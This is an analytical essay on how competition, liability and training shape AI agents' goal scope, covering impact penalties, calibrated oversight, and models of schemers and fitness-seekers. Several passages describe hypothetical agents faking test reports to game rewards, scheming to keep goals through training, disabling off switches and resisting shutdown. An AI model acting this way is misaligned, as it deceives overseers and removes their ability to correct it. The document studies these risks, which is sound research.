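Supervision costs explain why a single firm might choose a broader agent. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that many such choices together would amount to evolution by natural selection. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for it: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Things without genes can meet these conditions. Web browsers, for example, evolved as users left Internet Explorer for better products such as Chrome, and Microsoft moved to a browser built on the same technology as Chrome.

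AI agents seem to meet the conditions for natural selection easily. Armies, companies and private users want different things from them, so there will be many kinds of agent. Developers make new agents by modifying old ones, and even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse designs, data and training environments that worked before. Customers adopt some agents more than others, and competitors imitate the popular ones.

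A small advantage can have a large effect over repeated rounds of copying. Suppose a loosely constrained design starts with 1 per cent of the market, and each round multiplies the ratio of its share to a stricter design's by 1.1. It will have half the market after about 48 rounds, or about 11 if the multiplier is 1.5. Hendrycks stresses that the speed of evolution depends on the number of generations, and generations of AI may be very short.

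He tells a story, which he labels speculative, about which agents might spread. Companies give their agents goals such as designing the next car model, along with side-constraints such as "don't break the law". A less responsible company replaces that constraint with "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent has every option the law-abiding one has, plus a few more. It may seldom use the extra options, but it does better whenever they help.

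Goals become broader in the same story through a more ordinary process, in which each step follows from a good record and nobody has to be reckless. For a year, a company's AI produces successful targeted adverts from detailed descriptions written by staff. The company then realises it can save effort by asking for a new campaign based on what worked before. Supervisors stop checking the results after months or years without finding anything to correct. Eventually the company gives its AI systems bank accounts and the power to hire and fire people, because open-ended goals require them.

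Lewontin's conditions establish that selection will occur, but not which traits it will favour. Cattle breeders also copy the animals that suit them best, and the result is docile cattle. For weaker constraints to spread, obeying the constraint has to cost more than the penalties it avoids. Suppose breaking a rule would earn an amount g, the chance of getting caught is p, and the total penalty in fines, compensation and lost customers is F. Breaking the rule pays on average only if

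g > pF.

If the gain is $1 million and the chance of getting caught is 10 per cent, any penalty above $10 million removes the advantage.

In Hendrycks's example, the less constrained agent will risk getting caught "if the fines do not exceed the profits". When the expected penalty is high enough, that agent obeys the law too, provided it judges the odds correctly. If it misjudges them, its owner pays the fines and the stricter design does better. Strong enforcement could therefore make loosely constrained agents behave well without making them less common, and they would behave well only while the enforcement lasted.

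Hendrycks cites the history of AI research as evidence that competition already erodes safety. The chess program Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, was stronger and more versatile but much harder to understand. He concludes that the demand for performance has outweighed the economic incentives for safety. Developers did give up transparency for performance, but this is weak evidence about goals, since AlphaZero's goal was still to win board games. It is also weak evidence about harm, since the lost transparency hurt hardly anyone at the time.

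The "ruthless values" scenario is an extreme version of the argument from selection. Companies build many very capable AI systems, each of which faithfully serves its customer. The systems with the broadest goals and the least regard for moral, legal or social constraints gain the most influence, and systems with amoral goals eventually control the future. The broad goals here are ones for which more is always better, such as maximising profit, unlike finding a cure for a disease, which ends once the cure exists. Making AI more faithful to its users would not prevent this outcome, because in this scenario it already does what they want.

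The scenario works only if success gives the system itself more power. That might happen with an agent that controls money and can hire people, but when a translation program sells well, its owner gains the power. The law must also fail to restrain the ruthless systems while they are still weak enough to stop. However, most people's aims have limits, so sellers of restrained agents would have plenty of customers.

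But agents with bounded tasks can together pursue an unbounded goal. One might have the task of writing a plan to maximise a company's profit, and another the task of carrying out whatever plan it receives. A customer who preferred narrow agents could combine them into a broad one without noticing, much as in Carlsmith's example of the automated chief executive.

### How long a deliberate focus on narrow agents could last

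One critic of Barak and Edelman accepts much of their case, including that AI systems will probably have their greatest advantage over people in short, well-scoped decisions. It also helps that checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. If developers deliberately concentrated on narrow systems, they could significantly delay the point at which alignment failures become fatal, but not indefinitely.

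The critic's main worry is about how firms train their systems. Suppose a company wants an AI that writes good code. Staff could read the code, ask the AI to explain its decisions and grade it without running it, or they could run the code and see what users report in the first hour. Running the code gives better information, so companies that reward results will tend to get better programs. But rewarding results also rewards an AI for deleting evidence of faults or faking the users' reports.

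The company may discover some of this tampering weeks later and train the AI not to do it. The AI might then learn not to tamper at all, or it might learn to tamper only in ways that nobody will discover later. In the second case it has to look weeks ahead, so a company that wanted a short task done has ended up with an agent that has a longer-term goal. As a "wild guess", the critic put the chance of tampering becoming a significant problem at 40 per cent if training methods stayed roughly the same.

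In the discussion that followed, someone objected that businesses wouldn't ignore a problem that hurt their profits. They compared employing a dishonest AI to employing a dishonest accountant, which companies take expensive steps to avoid. The objector agreed that the worry would be convincing if AI were like climate change, which is hard to stop because emitters bear almost none of the damage. The critic replied that when a problem is common enough to affect profits, a company can usually train away the visible behaviour quickly, which stops the losses even if the underlying disposition hasn't changed.

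A policy of building only narrow agents could also fail because the meaning of "narrow" keeps changing. Suppose cautious companies build agents only for tasks of the length that current AI handles well. A company that cared only about profit would do much the same. If that length grows every year, the cautious companies' limit grows with it and adds no restraint of its own. To keep goals narrow, developers would have to solve long tasks using only systems trained on shorter ones.

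Short-term systems might be only slightly worse, but another of Barak and Edelman's critics suggests that even a modest advantage for long-term training, equivalent to perhaps 50 per cent more computing power, could persuade almost everyone to use it. Short-term systems could still become the norm if companies, regulators and the public agreed that long-term training was more dangerous. Without such an agreement, a firm that chose short-term training would give up an advantage that its rivals could take.

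### Rivals that bear different shares of the damage

Once a few companies can build planning agents, more will follow. Carlsmith expects these developers to differ in how cautious they are, how much they care about profit and how much they have to fear from regulators and courts. Those that spend less on safety may improve their systems faster. The others then have to reduce their precautions to keep up, or accept that the least careful developers will increasingly have the most powerful systems.

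In the previous section's model of scope, a firm that bears 20 per cent of the damage earns 4.17, while a rival that bears all of it earns 2.5. The first firm also chooses a broader goal, so if firms grow by reinvesting their profits, agents with broader goals will become more common.

This advantage comes entirely from the difference in what the two firms pay. If both bore all of the damage, both would choose the narrower goal and earn 2.5. The comparison therefore supports enforcing the same rules on every competitor. Costs still affect the choice of goal, since the firm that bears more of them chooses a narrower one.

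Enforcing rules evenly has worked in some competitive industries. Carlsmith observes that pharmaceutical companies gain from being first but have not raced to the bottom on safety. He thinks this may be because market forces, regulation and legal liability have kept minimum standards high enough. Aircraft makers also face large penalties. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

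Even large penalties may not deter people from taking a risk if they stand to gain more. Carlsmith imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees more intelligent than humans, which would design vaccines and winning election campaigns in return for food and entertainment, but might seize power if they got the chance. Many people would want to keep them in the laboratory, but a pandemic would create strong pressure to use them, and a candidate who refused their help might lose to one who accepted it. A penalty deters someone from taking such a risk only if they expect to be around to face it and would rather lose than be penalised.

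## The case that costs favour careful behaviour, whatever the goal

When an agent deletes a password file, the customer can see that the file is gone, but not what the agent was aiming at. Courts that award damages and training processes that deduct points also penalise what the agent did, because they can't observe its goal either. A developer can try to avoid these penalties by giving the agent a smaller goal, as Grace expects, or by keeping the goal and making the agent pursue it more carefully. People who hold the third view think that losses from side effects will mostly produce careful agents with goals as broad as buyers want.

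An agent might be careful because its developer designed its objective so that damaging side effects lower its score. Or damage might not count in its objective, and the agent might avoid overreach only because overreach brings punishment. The two agents behave alike as long as the punishment is reliable.

### Careful agents get larger jobs

In the simple model of scope, h measures how much damage an agent does at a given scope. Suppose the developer can lower h by making the agent more careful, a = b = 10, and the chooser bears all the damage (φ = 1). When h is 10, the chosen scope is 10/(10 + 10) = 0.5. When h falls to 2, the chosen scope rises to 10/(10 + 2) = 0.83, so the chooser gives the safer agent two-thirds more scope.

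The chooser's payoff also rises, from 2.5 to 4.17, so the improvement is worth up to 1.67 to them. A chooser who bears a fifth of the damage would pay only 0.64 for the improvement, and one who bears none would pay nothing. The third view therefore depends on the share of the damage that choosers bear as much as Grace's argument does, because choosers have no financial reason to want a careful agent either unless somebody makes them pay for damage.

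Damage falls by less than one might expect, because the extra scope offsets part of the improvement. Cutting h from 10 to 2 makes the agent five times safer at any given scope, but total damage falls only from 1.25 to 0.69. A safer agent can even do more damage. If h falls from 50 to 10, the chosen scope rises from 0.17 to 0.5 and the damage from 0.69 to 1.25. The change is still an improvement overall, because the chooser in this example bears all the losses and comes out ahead.

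### Penalising lost possibilities

An *impact penalty* is a term in an agent's objective that lowers its score for changing the world more than the task needs. It is meant to protect things the goal leaves out, without anyone having to list them. The goal can stay broad because the penalty applies to whatever the agent does while pursuing it.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a side-effect penalty in terms of two design choices, a baseline state and a measure of how far the world has moved from it. At each step, the agent receives its task reward minus β times that distance. The weight β should be large enough to outweigh the few seconds an agent saves by walking through a vase, but small enough that the agent will still break eggs to make an omelette.

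Their measure is called relative reachability. Write R(x; y) for how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. If x is the current state, x′ is the baseline and |S| is the number of possible states, the distance is

d(x; x′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(x′; y) − R(x; y), 0),

where the sum runs over every state y. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can reach y at all and 0 if it can't, so d is the fraction of states that have become unreachable. Suppose a room contains several vases and any combination of whole and broken ones is initially possible. Breaking one vase rules out half of all states, a penalty of 0.5, and breaking a second raises it to 0.75. A cruder penalty, which asks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline, reaches its maximum with the first vase and leaves no reason to spare the others.

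The choice of baseline can create odd incentives. In one test environment, a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, an agent that compares the world with its starting state takes the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it, because eating is irreversible. Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted solves that problem but causes another. An agent with this baseline earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts the vase back so that it breaks, as it would have without the agent.

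Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the current world with the one that would exist if the agent had taken the same actions up to its last step and then done nothing. This baseline needs a forecast of delayed effects. Without one, an agent could put a vase on a conveyor belt and incur no penalty when the vase broke two steps later. With the forecast, the relative reachability penalty avoided the bad behaviour in all three main test environments.

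These environments are gridworlds, tiny simulated rooms in which an agent moves from square to square. The exact method compares every pair of states, which is impossible in anything much larger. It also assumes that doing nothing is harmless. If the driver of a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, and compared with a crash, spilling coffee on the seats would incur no penalty.

### Penalising changes in what the agent could achieve

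Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use a different measure, the agent's ability to achieve other goals. They call their method attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect to earn on that goal after taking action a in state s. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. Then

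Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

and the agent's reward R(s, a) becomes

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s).

In an invented example, a robot has two auxiliary goals, worth 6 and 4 if it stands still, so penalties are divided by 10. Walking through a vase saves time and earns an extra 0.05 of task reward, but lowers the second value from 4 to 1, a penalty of 0.3 after scaling. Going round the vase lowers the first value from 6 to 5.9, a scaled penalty of 0.01. With λ = 0.67, the weighted penalty is about 0.20 for the shortcut and less than 0.01 for the detour, so the robot goes round. With λ = 0.1, the weighted penalty for the shortcut is only 0.03, less than the 0.05 it earns, so the robot breaks the vase. The robot's choice changes at a λ of about 0.17.

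A very large λ doesn't work either. In the 2019 tests, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the run, so every auxiliary value dropped to zero because the agent could achieve nothing else. The scaled penalty was then exactly 1, which made finishing the task worth 1 − λ. An agent with λ above 1 never finished, since doing so would have earned it a negative reward.

According to Turner and colleagues, random goals can protect things people care about because the same events tend to help or hinder many goals at once. Broken equipment, for example, is useless for making any kind of widget. In one of their gridworlds, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

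The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, which matters for instrumental convergence. Disabling its off switch makes an agent better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage an agent from doing so. In the 2019 tests, the version that penalised only losses disabled the switch, while the full version left it alone and passed all five tests. However, a simplified version that learned without a model of its environment also failed the switch test, because the shutdown came two steps after the choice that could prevent it. Penalising gains also makes many useful projects less attractive, because they increase what an agent can do.

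*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a video game with billions of possible states. The player creates or removes coloured cells, which live or die depending on neighbouring cells, and can easily wreck green patterns unrelated to the task. The agent used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network generated from random exploration. The table compares this agent with one trained in the same way but without the penalty.

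| Task | Side effects relative to the unpenalised agent | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Creating cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Creating cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Creating cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Removing cells | About 75% | Similar |

The higher rewards are surprising, since a penalty can only restrict what an ideal agent would do. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn faster. If a precaution does not reduce performance, companies can justify it commercially even without the threat of a lawsuit. But there were only four tasks, the results varied among them, and the agents played the same levels they had trained on. When training covered more levels, side effects tended to increase. Raising λ from its default of 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more conservative, and raising it further made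 the agent stop moving.

Someone has to choose λ, the weight on the impact penalty, and the choice is partly a business decision, because an agent that avoids all damage by doing nothing will have no customers. A developer who pays for a fifth of the damage has reason to choose a lower λ than one who pays for all of it. The penalty therefore builds the developer's incentives into the agent's objective without improving them.

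### Keeping future tasks possible

The future-tasks method of Krakovna and colleagues rewards the agent for leaving its environment in a state where it can still do other tasks, since someone may ask for one after the current task. Each possible future task is to reach some state. If the agent could reach that state in n steps, the task has value γⁿ, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a task ten steps away has a value of about 0.90, and a task that has become impossible has a value of 0. The agent's extra reward is proportional to the average of these values.

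By itself, this gives the agent a reason to take sushi from a customer who is about to eat it, because a future task might involve the sushi. The method therefore compares the agent with a hypothetical second agent that has done nothing since the start, and scores each task using the lower of the two agents' values. If the customer would have eaten the sushi, tasks that involve it are worth zero to the second agent, so the real agent gains nothing by taking it. Krakovna and colleagues proved that, in environments without randomness, this removes the incentive to interfere.

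The exact version caused no side effects and no interference in the four gridworlds small enough to compute. It ran out of memory on a larger puzzle with three boxes and three coins. An approximate version, which estimated the values with a neural network, averaged about one side effect per run on that puzzle, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

This method compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the beginning, the same baseline that led an agent to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues now defend it with the example of an agent that has to go to a shop and opens the front door, letting in a draught that threatens to knock over a vase. If the penalty is instead based on what would have happened had the agent done nothing at the latest step only, the agent is penalised for the expected breakage when it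 opens the door. It then has no further reason to close the door, because the broken vase has become the default outcome. With the baseline of inaction from the beginning, the agent closes the door.

Closing the door and returning the vase to the belt both cancel an effect of the agent's own actions. People want the door closed but don't want the vase returned, because rescuing the vase was the purpose of the task and the draught was an accident. A general penalty doesn't distinguish between these effects, so the designer still has to supply some knowledge of what people want. The future tasks are also the agent's own, so using them does not answer the objection in *Be Considerate* that a change may preserve one party's options while reducing another's.

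### Adjusting the penalty after each loss

Even a good impact penalty comes with no rule for choosing its weight, λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a method that adjusts this weight while the agent works. The agent proposes several actions and scores each by its own preferences. Several overseers, which may be weaker AI models, also score them. The penalty for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for that action and their scores for a safe default. The system picks the action for which the agent's score minus λ times the penalty is highest.

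After every action, somebody or something reports a loss ℓ between 0 and 1. The system then updates λ by the rule

λ(next) = λ + η(ℓ − α),

where α is the loss rate the operator will tolerate and η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose both are 0.1. Each violation raises λ by 0.09 and each clean action lowers it by 0.01, so λ is stable when one action in ten is a violation. If violations become more common, the agent becomes more cautious until the rate falls again.

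Overman and Bayati proved that the average loss settles at or below α whatever situations the agent meets, provided that the default action is harmless and the overseers can distinguish it from the alternatives. The guarantee becomes tighter as the agent takes more actions. If λ has to rise by 1 before the agent always chooses the default, and η is 0.1, the average loss could exceed α by as much as 0.11 over the first 100 actions, but by at most 0.01 over the first 1,100.

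They tested the method on text adventure games in which a player can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. One model played, and five instances of a weaker model acted as overseers, each checking for one kind of wrongdoing, such as harm or dishonesty. Only avoidable violations counted as losses. The table gives averages for one game over ten runs of 100 steps each.

| Setting | Violation rate | Reward in the game |
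|---|---|---|
| Always the least harmful option | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The loosest target removed about two-fifths of the violations with no visible loss of reward, while the strictest reduced the reward by more than a quarter. With ten runs per setting, the small difference between the last two rewards means little. A separate test on software repairs used a coding agent instructed to misbehave on some jobs. The violation rate again stayed close to the target, but the agent solved fewer problems as the target became stricter.

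This is the closest existing match to the idea that agents learn from losses to be careful. The operator sets a tolerable rate of damage, and the agent keeps its goal and as much freedom as that rate allows. But λ responds only to reported losses. If an agent damages a stranger's data and the operator never hears of it, the system records the action as harmless and becomes slightly less cautious. Each loss is also capped at 1, however large, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling an average rate is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

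### Teaching careful habits to language models

Most current agents are language models that call tools, and their developers can also try to make them careful through training examples. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office in which each tool is labelled by its effect: computing something, reading data, changing data in a way someone can correct later, or doing something irreversible. Sending an email is irreversible because nobody can make the recipients forget it. The agent must ask before any irreversible action, read data before changing it, and never repeat an action that would create a duplicate, such as a second order.

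Training on examples of good behaviour raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B, a small model, from 53 to 99 per cent on familiar kinds of task, and from 74 to 83 per cent in a simulated online shop it had never seen. In this setting, further training that penalised specific bad actions brought no additional improvement.

The careful habits transferred only partly to new tools. A model that never saw the effect labels learned to ask for confirmation before using tools with particular names, and lost much of the habit when the names changed. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little. Larger models may generalise better, but the result shows that an agent can pass a test of carefulness without learning a rule as general as "ask before doing something irreversible".

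### Well-behaved agents with different motives

Careful behaviour could have several causes, including a habit of asking before using certain tools. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, a way to predict which motives training is likely to favour. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, summarises and extends the model.

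The model is a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. It starts with a *cognitive pattern*, a part of an AI's internal processing that affects its behaviour. The pattern leads to actions, the actions affect the reward, and high reward strengthens the pattern. If the pattern survives training and the developer releases the system, the pattern influences what the AI does in use. That influence has further consequences, such as money or power. A pattern is "fit" if the actions it produces cause it to have influence after release. Three kinds of motive can make a pattern very fit.

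*Fitness-seekers* aim at that influence itself, or at something just before it in the graph, such as reward. *Schemers* aim at something after it. A schemer might want power in ten years' time and behave well in training so that it can act later. The remaining possibility is a mixture of narrower drives, each tending to produce rewarded actions in the situations that training covers. Some of these drives may be harmless, such as checking before deleting, and others less so, such as flattering users.

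Suppose training reliably punishes an agent for deleting credentials. A fitness-seeker keeps .env.old because deleting it would lower its reward. A schemer keeps it because deleting it might lead the developer to retrain the model. An agent with a suitable mixture of drives keeps it because it has a habit of leaving such files alone. The developer sees the same result in all three cases, so punishing the deletion can't determine which motive the agent ends up with.

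The difference appears when conditions change. The fitness-seeker's restraint may fail when a harmful action would score well because nobody can detect the harm. A schemer might abandon its restraint if it could gain power without anyone stopping it. A habit of restraint may not apply to an unfamiliar kind of file, which could cause an accident but is unlikely to lead to planned harm.

Motives also differ in how far ahead their goals extend. A typical reward-seeker cares about the current *episode*, the set of actions that share a reward. Its goal is narrow in time if each small job is an episode, but spans months if a single reward covers a whole deployment. Redwood Research thinks seizing control would be a much more plausible way to score well in the second case.

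An agent might even aim only at the reward for its current action. When a job has a single reward at the end, every action shares it, so the agent does best by contributing to the whole job, as any other reward-seeker would. In ordinary use it would be just as productive on long assignments, but it could take over very little with one action. Buyers could then get work of broad scope from an agent whose own goal is extremely narrow in time. Nobody yet knows how to produce such a motive reliably, although the essay discusses a training method that might favour it.

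Redwood Research also describes how efforts to remove bad motives could make things worse. A developer might offer a model full control over its own reward in a sealed environment and see whether it sets the reward to the maximum. A simple reward-seeker probably would, if it believed the offer. If the developer then trains the model not to do this, the model could acquire a better motive, but it could also learn to disbelieve such offers or to give up reward now to survive selection. The safe response is to keep the test out of training, but the developer may then keep finding the same problem. A developer with rivals close behind must choose between releasing a visibly misaligned model, training away the warning signs and falling behind.

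The model leaves out some influences on an agent's motives, including what an AI might conclude by reflecting on its own aims and what it might pick up after release through memory or contact with other AI systems. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

### Whether training favours long-term goals

The critic of Barak and Edelman who worried about AI systems tampering with their test results also gives a reason to expect schemers. Training adjusts a model to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how badly it is doing. If the model happens to acquire a long-term goal and understands that it is in training, it has a reason to keep its loss low so that training does not change the goal. The goal will usually have a better chance of success if the released system still has it. A very wide range of long-term goals would give the model this reason to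 keep its loss low, but very few short-term goals would lead to a low loss across all of training, because such a goal would have to amount to "minimise the loss".

If so, training on short tasks with heavy penalties for overreach could still produce an agent with a broad goal. Developers couldn't easily correct this by testing behaviour, since a model whose goal is low loss will adopt whatever behaviour the test rewards. The critic called the argument speculative but plausible, and estimated about a 25 per cent chance of a serious problem that arrives soon and resists simple fixes.

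The obvious weakness is that the argument is based on the number of goals, without accounting for how likely training is to produce each one. Suppose a million long-term goals would lead to a low loss and only one short-term goal would. If training is a billion times more likely to produce the short-term goal than any particular long-term one, the short-term goal is still a thousand times more likely than all the others together. The critic doesn't claim to know these probabilities and calls the outcome a messy empirical question. Barak and Edelman's side of the discussion similarly argued that intuitions about what training favours are probably unreliable without close parallels in existing systems.

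Redwood Research offers a more specific reason to doubt that schemers will be common. A schemer needs extra reasoning, roughly "behave well only while this serves the long-term goal". During training, behaving well always serves the goal, so the check for exceptions never affects the outcome. That check might gradually disappear, leaving an agent that seeks reward. This argument favours fitness-seekers over schemers, but not either of them over a mixture of narrow drives.

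Narrow drives may be simpler to learn. A model can learn to ask before deleting files long before it can work out how training affects its future. By the time it understands enough to scheme, its habits may already earn nearly full reward, so further training would do little to replace them. Kovalenko and Redchych's tool-using models fit this picture, since they learned a habit tied to certain names rather than a general aim. But they were small models copying good examples, and the argument about loss concerns much more capable ones. Redwood Research also notes a point in favour of a single goal that is useful everywhere, which is that training reinforces it on every task but reinforces each narrow drive only where that drive applies.

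Barak and Edelman's side also argued that deception would have to be extremely consistent to defeat their case, because if only some systems became schemers, developers could still build useful short-term AI. The critic agreed that inconsistency would help, but pointed out that developers might be unable to tell the schemers from the rest. Developers might also find models that openly seek reward too troublesome to use and, by rejecting them, select for models that hide their aims.

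### A simulation of selection by imperfect tests

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) uses a computer simulation to study a related problem. Each simulated AI model is a collection of "beliefs". Each belief has an alignment signal, which is its effect on the model's test score, and a number for its true value to the world. A belief is deceptive if its signal is positive and its value is negative. Models with higher test scores leave more descendants in the next generation, much as developers build on their most successful systems.

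The simulation has five levels of increasing complexity, and Eicher ran every setting at least 50 times. In the simplest level, a parameter ρ sets the correlation between signal and value. Improving the test by raising ρ reduced the final share of deceptive beliefs, from about 35 per cent with no correlation to zero with perfect correlation. Changing how strongly the same test affected reproduction made little difference, and the final share stayed between 19 and 21 per cent.

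The third level divides beliefs into benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. Benign and deceptive beliefs have equally good signals on average, so the tests can't separate them. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10 per cent of beliefs at the start, 32 per cent of the final beliefs were deceptive. Selection probably did not cause all of that increase. The starting figure counts only the deceptive cluster, while the final figure counts every belief with a positive signal and a negative value, which may include some from the neutral cluster.

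Eicher tried several remedies at the most complicated level. When evaluators gradually became better at recognising true value, the deceptive share fell by 4.4 percentage points compared with the unmodified simulation, but test scores fell too. Updating the tests to target common deceptive beliefs, when done alone, slightly lowered the models' true value. Combining both remedies with mutation, which introduces random new beliefs, cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value without lowering test scores. A developer who can't accept a lower score would therefore have to improve several things at once. Eicher didn't test the remedies in pairs, so we don't know whether all three are necessary.

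These beliefs are only pairs of numbers, and nothing in the simulation reasons or plans, so it can't settle whether real models become schemers. It also leaves out the costs of side effects, so a belief with a terrible effect on the world reproduces just as well as a harmless one with the same signal. A developer who bears none of those costs is in the same situation. Eicher suggests a future version in which sufficiently harmful beliefs carry a heavy penalty. Lawsuits and lost customers might penalise real developers in a similar way, but only when somebody notices the harm and traces it to the agent.

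## Whether a narrower goal causes fewer side effects

For a developer that expects to pay for its agents' accidents, narrower goals are worth the lost business only if they lead to less damage. Grace's argument assumes that they do. The argument from competition assumes it too, because it treats accidents as something developers must accept to pursue ambitious goals. If narrowing goals does little to reduce damage, developers should work on making agents careful instead, as the third view holds.

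### Counting a million paperclips

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns everything within reach into paperclips. Giving it the narrower goal of making exactly one million would not limit the resources it might use, because it could never be certain that it had finished. It would always have some reason to count again and to build more equipment for counting.

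Suppose the AI thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its count is wrong, and that each recount halves this chance because the AI corrects any mistake it finds. If success is worth 1, the nth recount is worth 0.001/2ⁿ. This value is never zero, so an AI that cares only about success never stops recounting. If each recount also uses up something the AI values only a millionth as much as success, the AI stops after nine recounts.

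This is roughly why people, who have other things to do, don't spend their lives checking that they locked the door. But giving an agent more aims helps only if those aims conflict with endless checking. For example, an agent that wanted a designer suit, a handbag and an expensive watch would have three purchases to authenticate instead of one.

Another remedy is to limit the goal in time as well as size. If the order is for a million paperclips today, nothing the AI does after midnight can change whether it succeeded, so it has no reason to keep recounting them. "As soon as possible" sets no such deadline. An agent told to deliver milk as soon as possible will deliver the milk first, because doing anything else first would delay it. Afterwards there is still a tiny chance that it only thinks it delivered the milk, and if so, the sooner it finds out the better, so it has the same reason to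 keep checking as the paperclip maker. A deadline of ten minutes would remove that reason once the ten minutes had passed.

A deadline doesn't restrict what an agent does before it. The broomstick had only until one o'clock, but that was enough time to flood the workshop. A more capable agent can do more damage in ten minutes, so a deadline gives less protection against it. The deadline also has to be part of the agent's goal, not just its instructions. If training has produced an agent that simply wants the user to have milk, it may not treat the ten-minute limit as binding.

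Goals that repeat are harder to judge. An AI that must make ten million paperclips every year has no final deadline, so it must also consider next year's target. Seizing the world's resources to recount this year's paperclips might cause a disaster or provoke people into fighting back, and either could stop production. After thousands of recounts, those dangers are more likely than a miscount. This argument is strongest while people can still resist effectively. It also depends on the agent wanting to keep operating, which gives it a lasting reason to avoid shutdown. Many commercial agents would have repeating goals, such as keeping a website running.

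### When power is worth the trouble

The paperclip problem is one example of instrumental convergence. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* distinguishes two claims that people often confuse under that name. The first, that resources might help an agent achieve its goal, doesn't imply the second, that the agent should try to get them. For example, being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but trying to become one would take too much time and would probably fail.

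Gallow also uses the example of an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing new technology would delay the milk, so the agent would be irrational to do either. Gallow's point holds until the delivery, though the checking problem complicates what the agent does afterward.

A simple calculation shows how the length of a goal matters. Suppose an agent can spend *a* days acquiring resources that would then make it *k* times as productive. If it has T days in total, acquiring the resources pays only if k(T − a) > T, which means

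T > ka/(k − 1).

If resources take 100 days to acquire and double an agent's productivity, they are worth acquiring only for goals longer than 200 days. An agent with a week-long job would ignore them. But if a more capable agent could acquire them in one day, the threshold would fall to two days, and they would be worth acquiring even for the week-long job. Limiting goals to a fixed length therefore gives less protection as agents improve.

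To test the wider claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices it would probably make. For any two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each one. This doesn't refute instrumental convergence, which is a claim about what is likely. But the only general biases Gallow finds are towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping current desires, and towards choices that give the agent more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, developing technology or improving its own intelligence.

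The bias against leaving things to chance counts against the idea that small goals are safe, since an agent can leave less to chance by recounting its paperclips. But the bias only makes such choices more likely. It doesn't imply that the agent will pursue a little more certainty whatever the downsides.

Random desires are also an odd model of commercial agents. Gallow accepts the assumption for the sake of argument, but agrees that an agent trained for a task may be more likely to want to do it. The analysis of costs applies to commercial agents more directly. A cost to an agent is something the agent doesn't want, so damage to a stranger's database is a cost only if the agent cares about the database or something that depends on it. Gallow has other uses for the time it would take to become a billionaire, but an agent with one small goal may have no comparable reason to hold back.

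Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usual defences of instrumental convergence don't establish a claim strong enough to predict catastrophe. They would have to show that agents will seek so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity, not just that power is useful or that agents will seek some of it. Thorstad would find more money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare matter too.

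A misaligned goal isn't necessarily dangerous. An agent that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but hardly a threat. Thorstad thinks the known examples of learned goals going wrong are too mild to show a serious threat, and they often come from very simple systems. In one example, an agent trained to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Language models understand much more than these systems about what people want. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research.

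GPT-4o's answer shows that a model can recognise a bad way of achieving a goal. It is weaker evidence of what an agent will do during a task, when the bad method is available and nobody has asked about ethics.

Thorstad also criticises a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They showed that, for most ways of assigning rewards to an agent's possible states, the best choice tends to be the one that keeps more options open. Being switched off leaves no options, so under most reward assignments the agent does better to avoid it. In a simplified version, an agent can end in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off. Each state is equally likely to be its favourite, so it prefers being switched off only one time in ten.

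Thorstad replaces the "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, in which it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland contains 91 states and there are nine others, the same counting suggests that the agent will choose Dreamland 91 per cent of the time. Developers could then remove the danger by telling agents about Dreamland. If that sounds absurd because a sensible agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike, then counting states was already a poor way to predict its behaviour.

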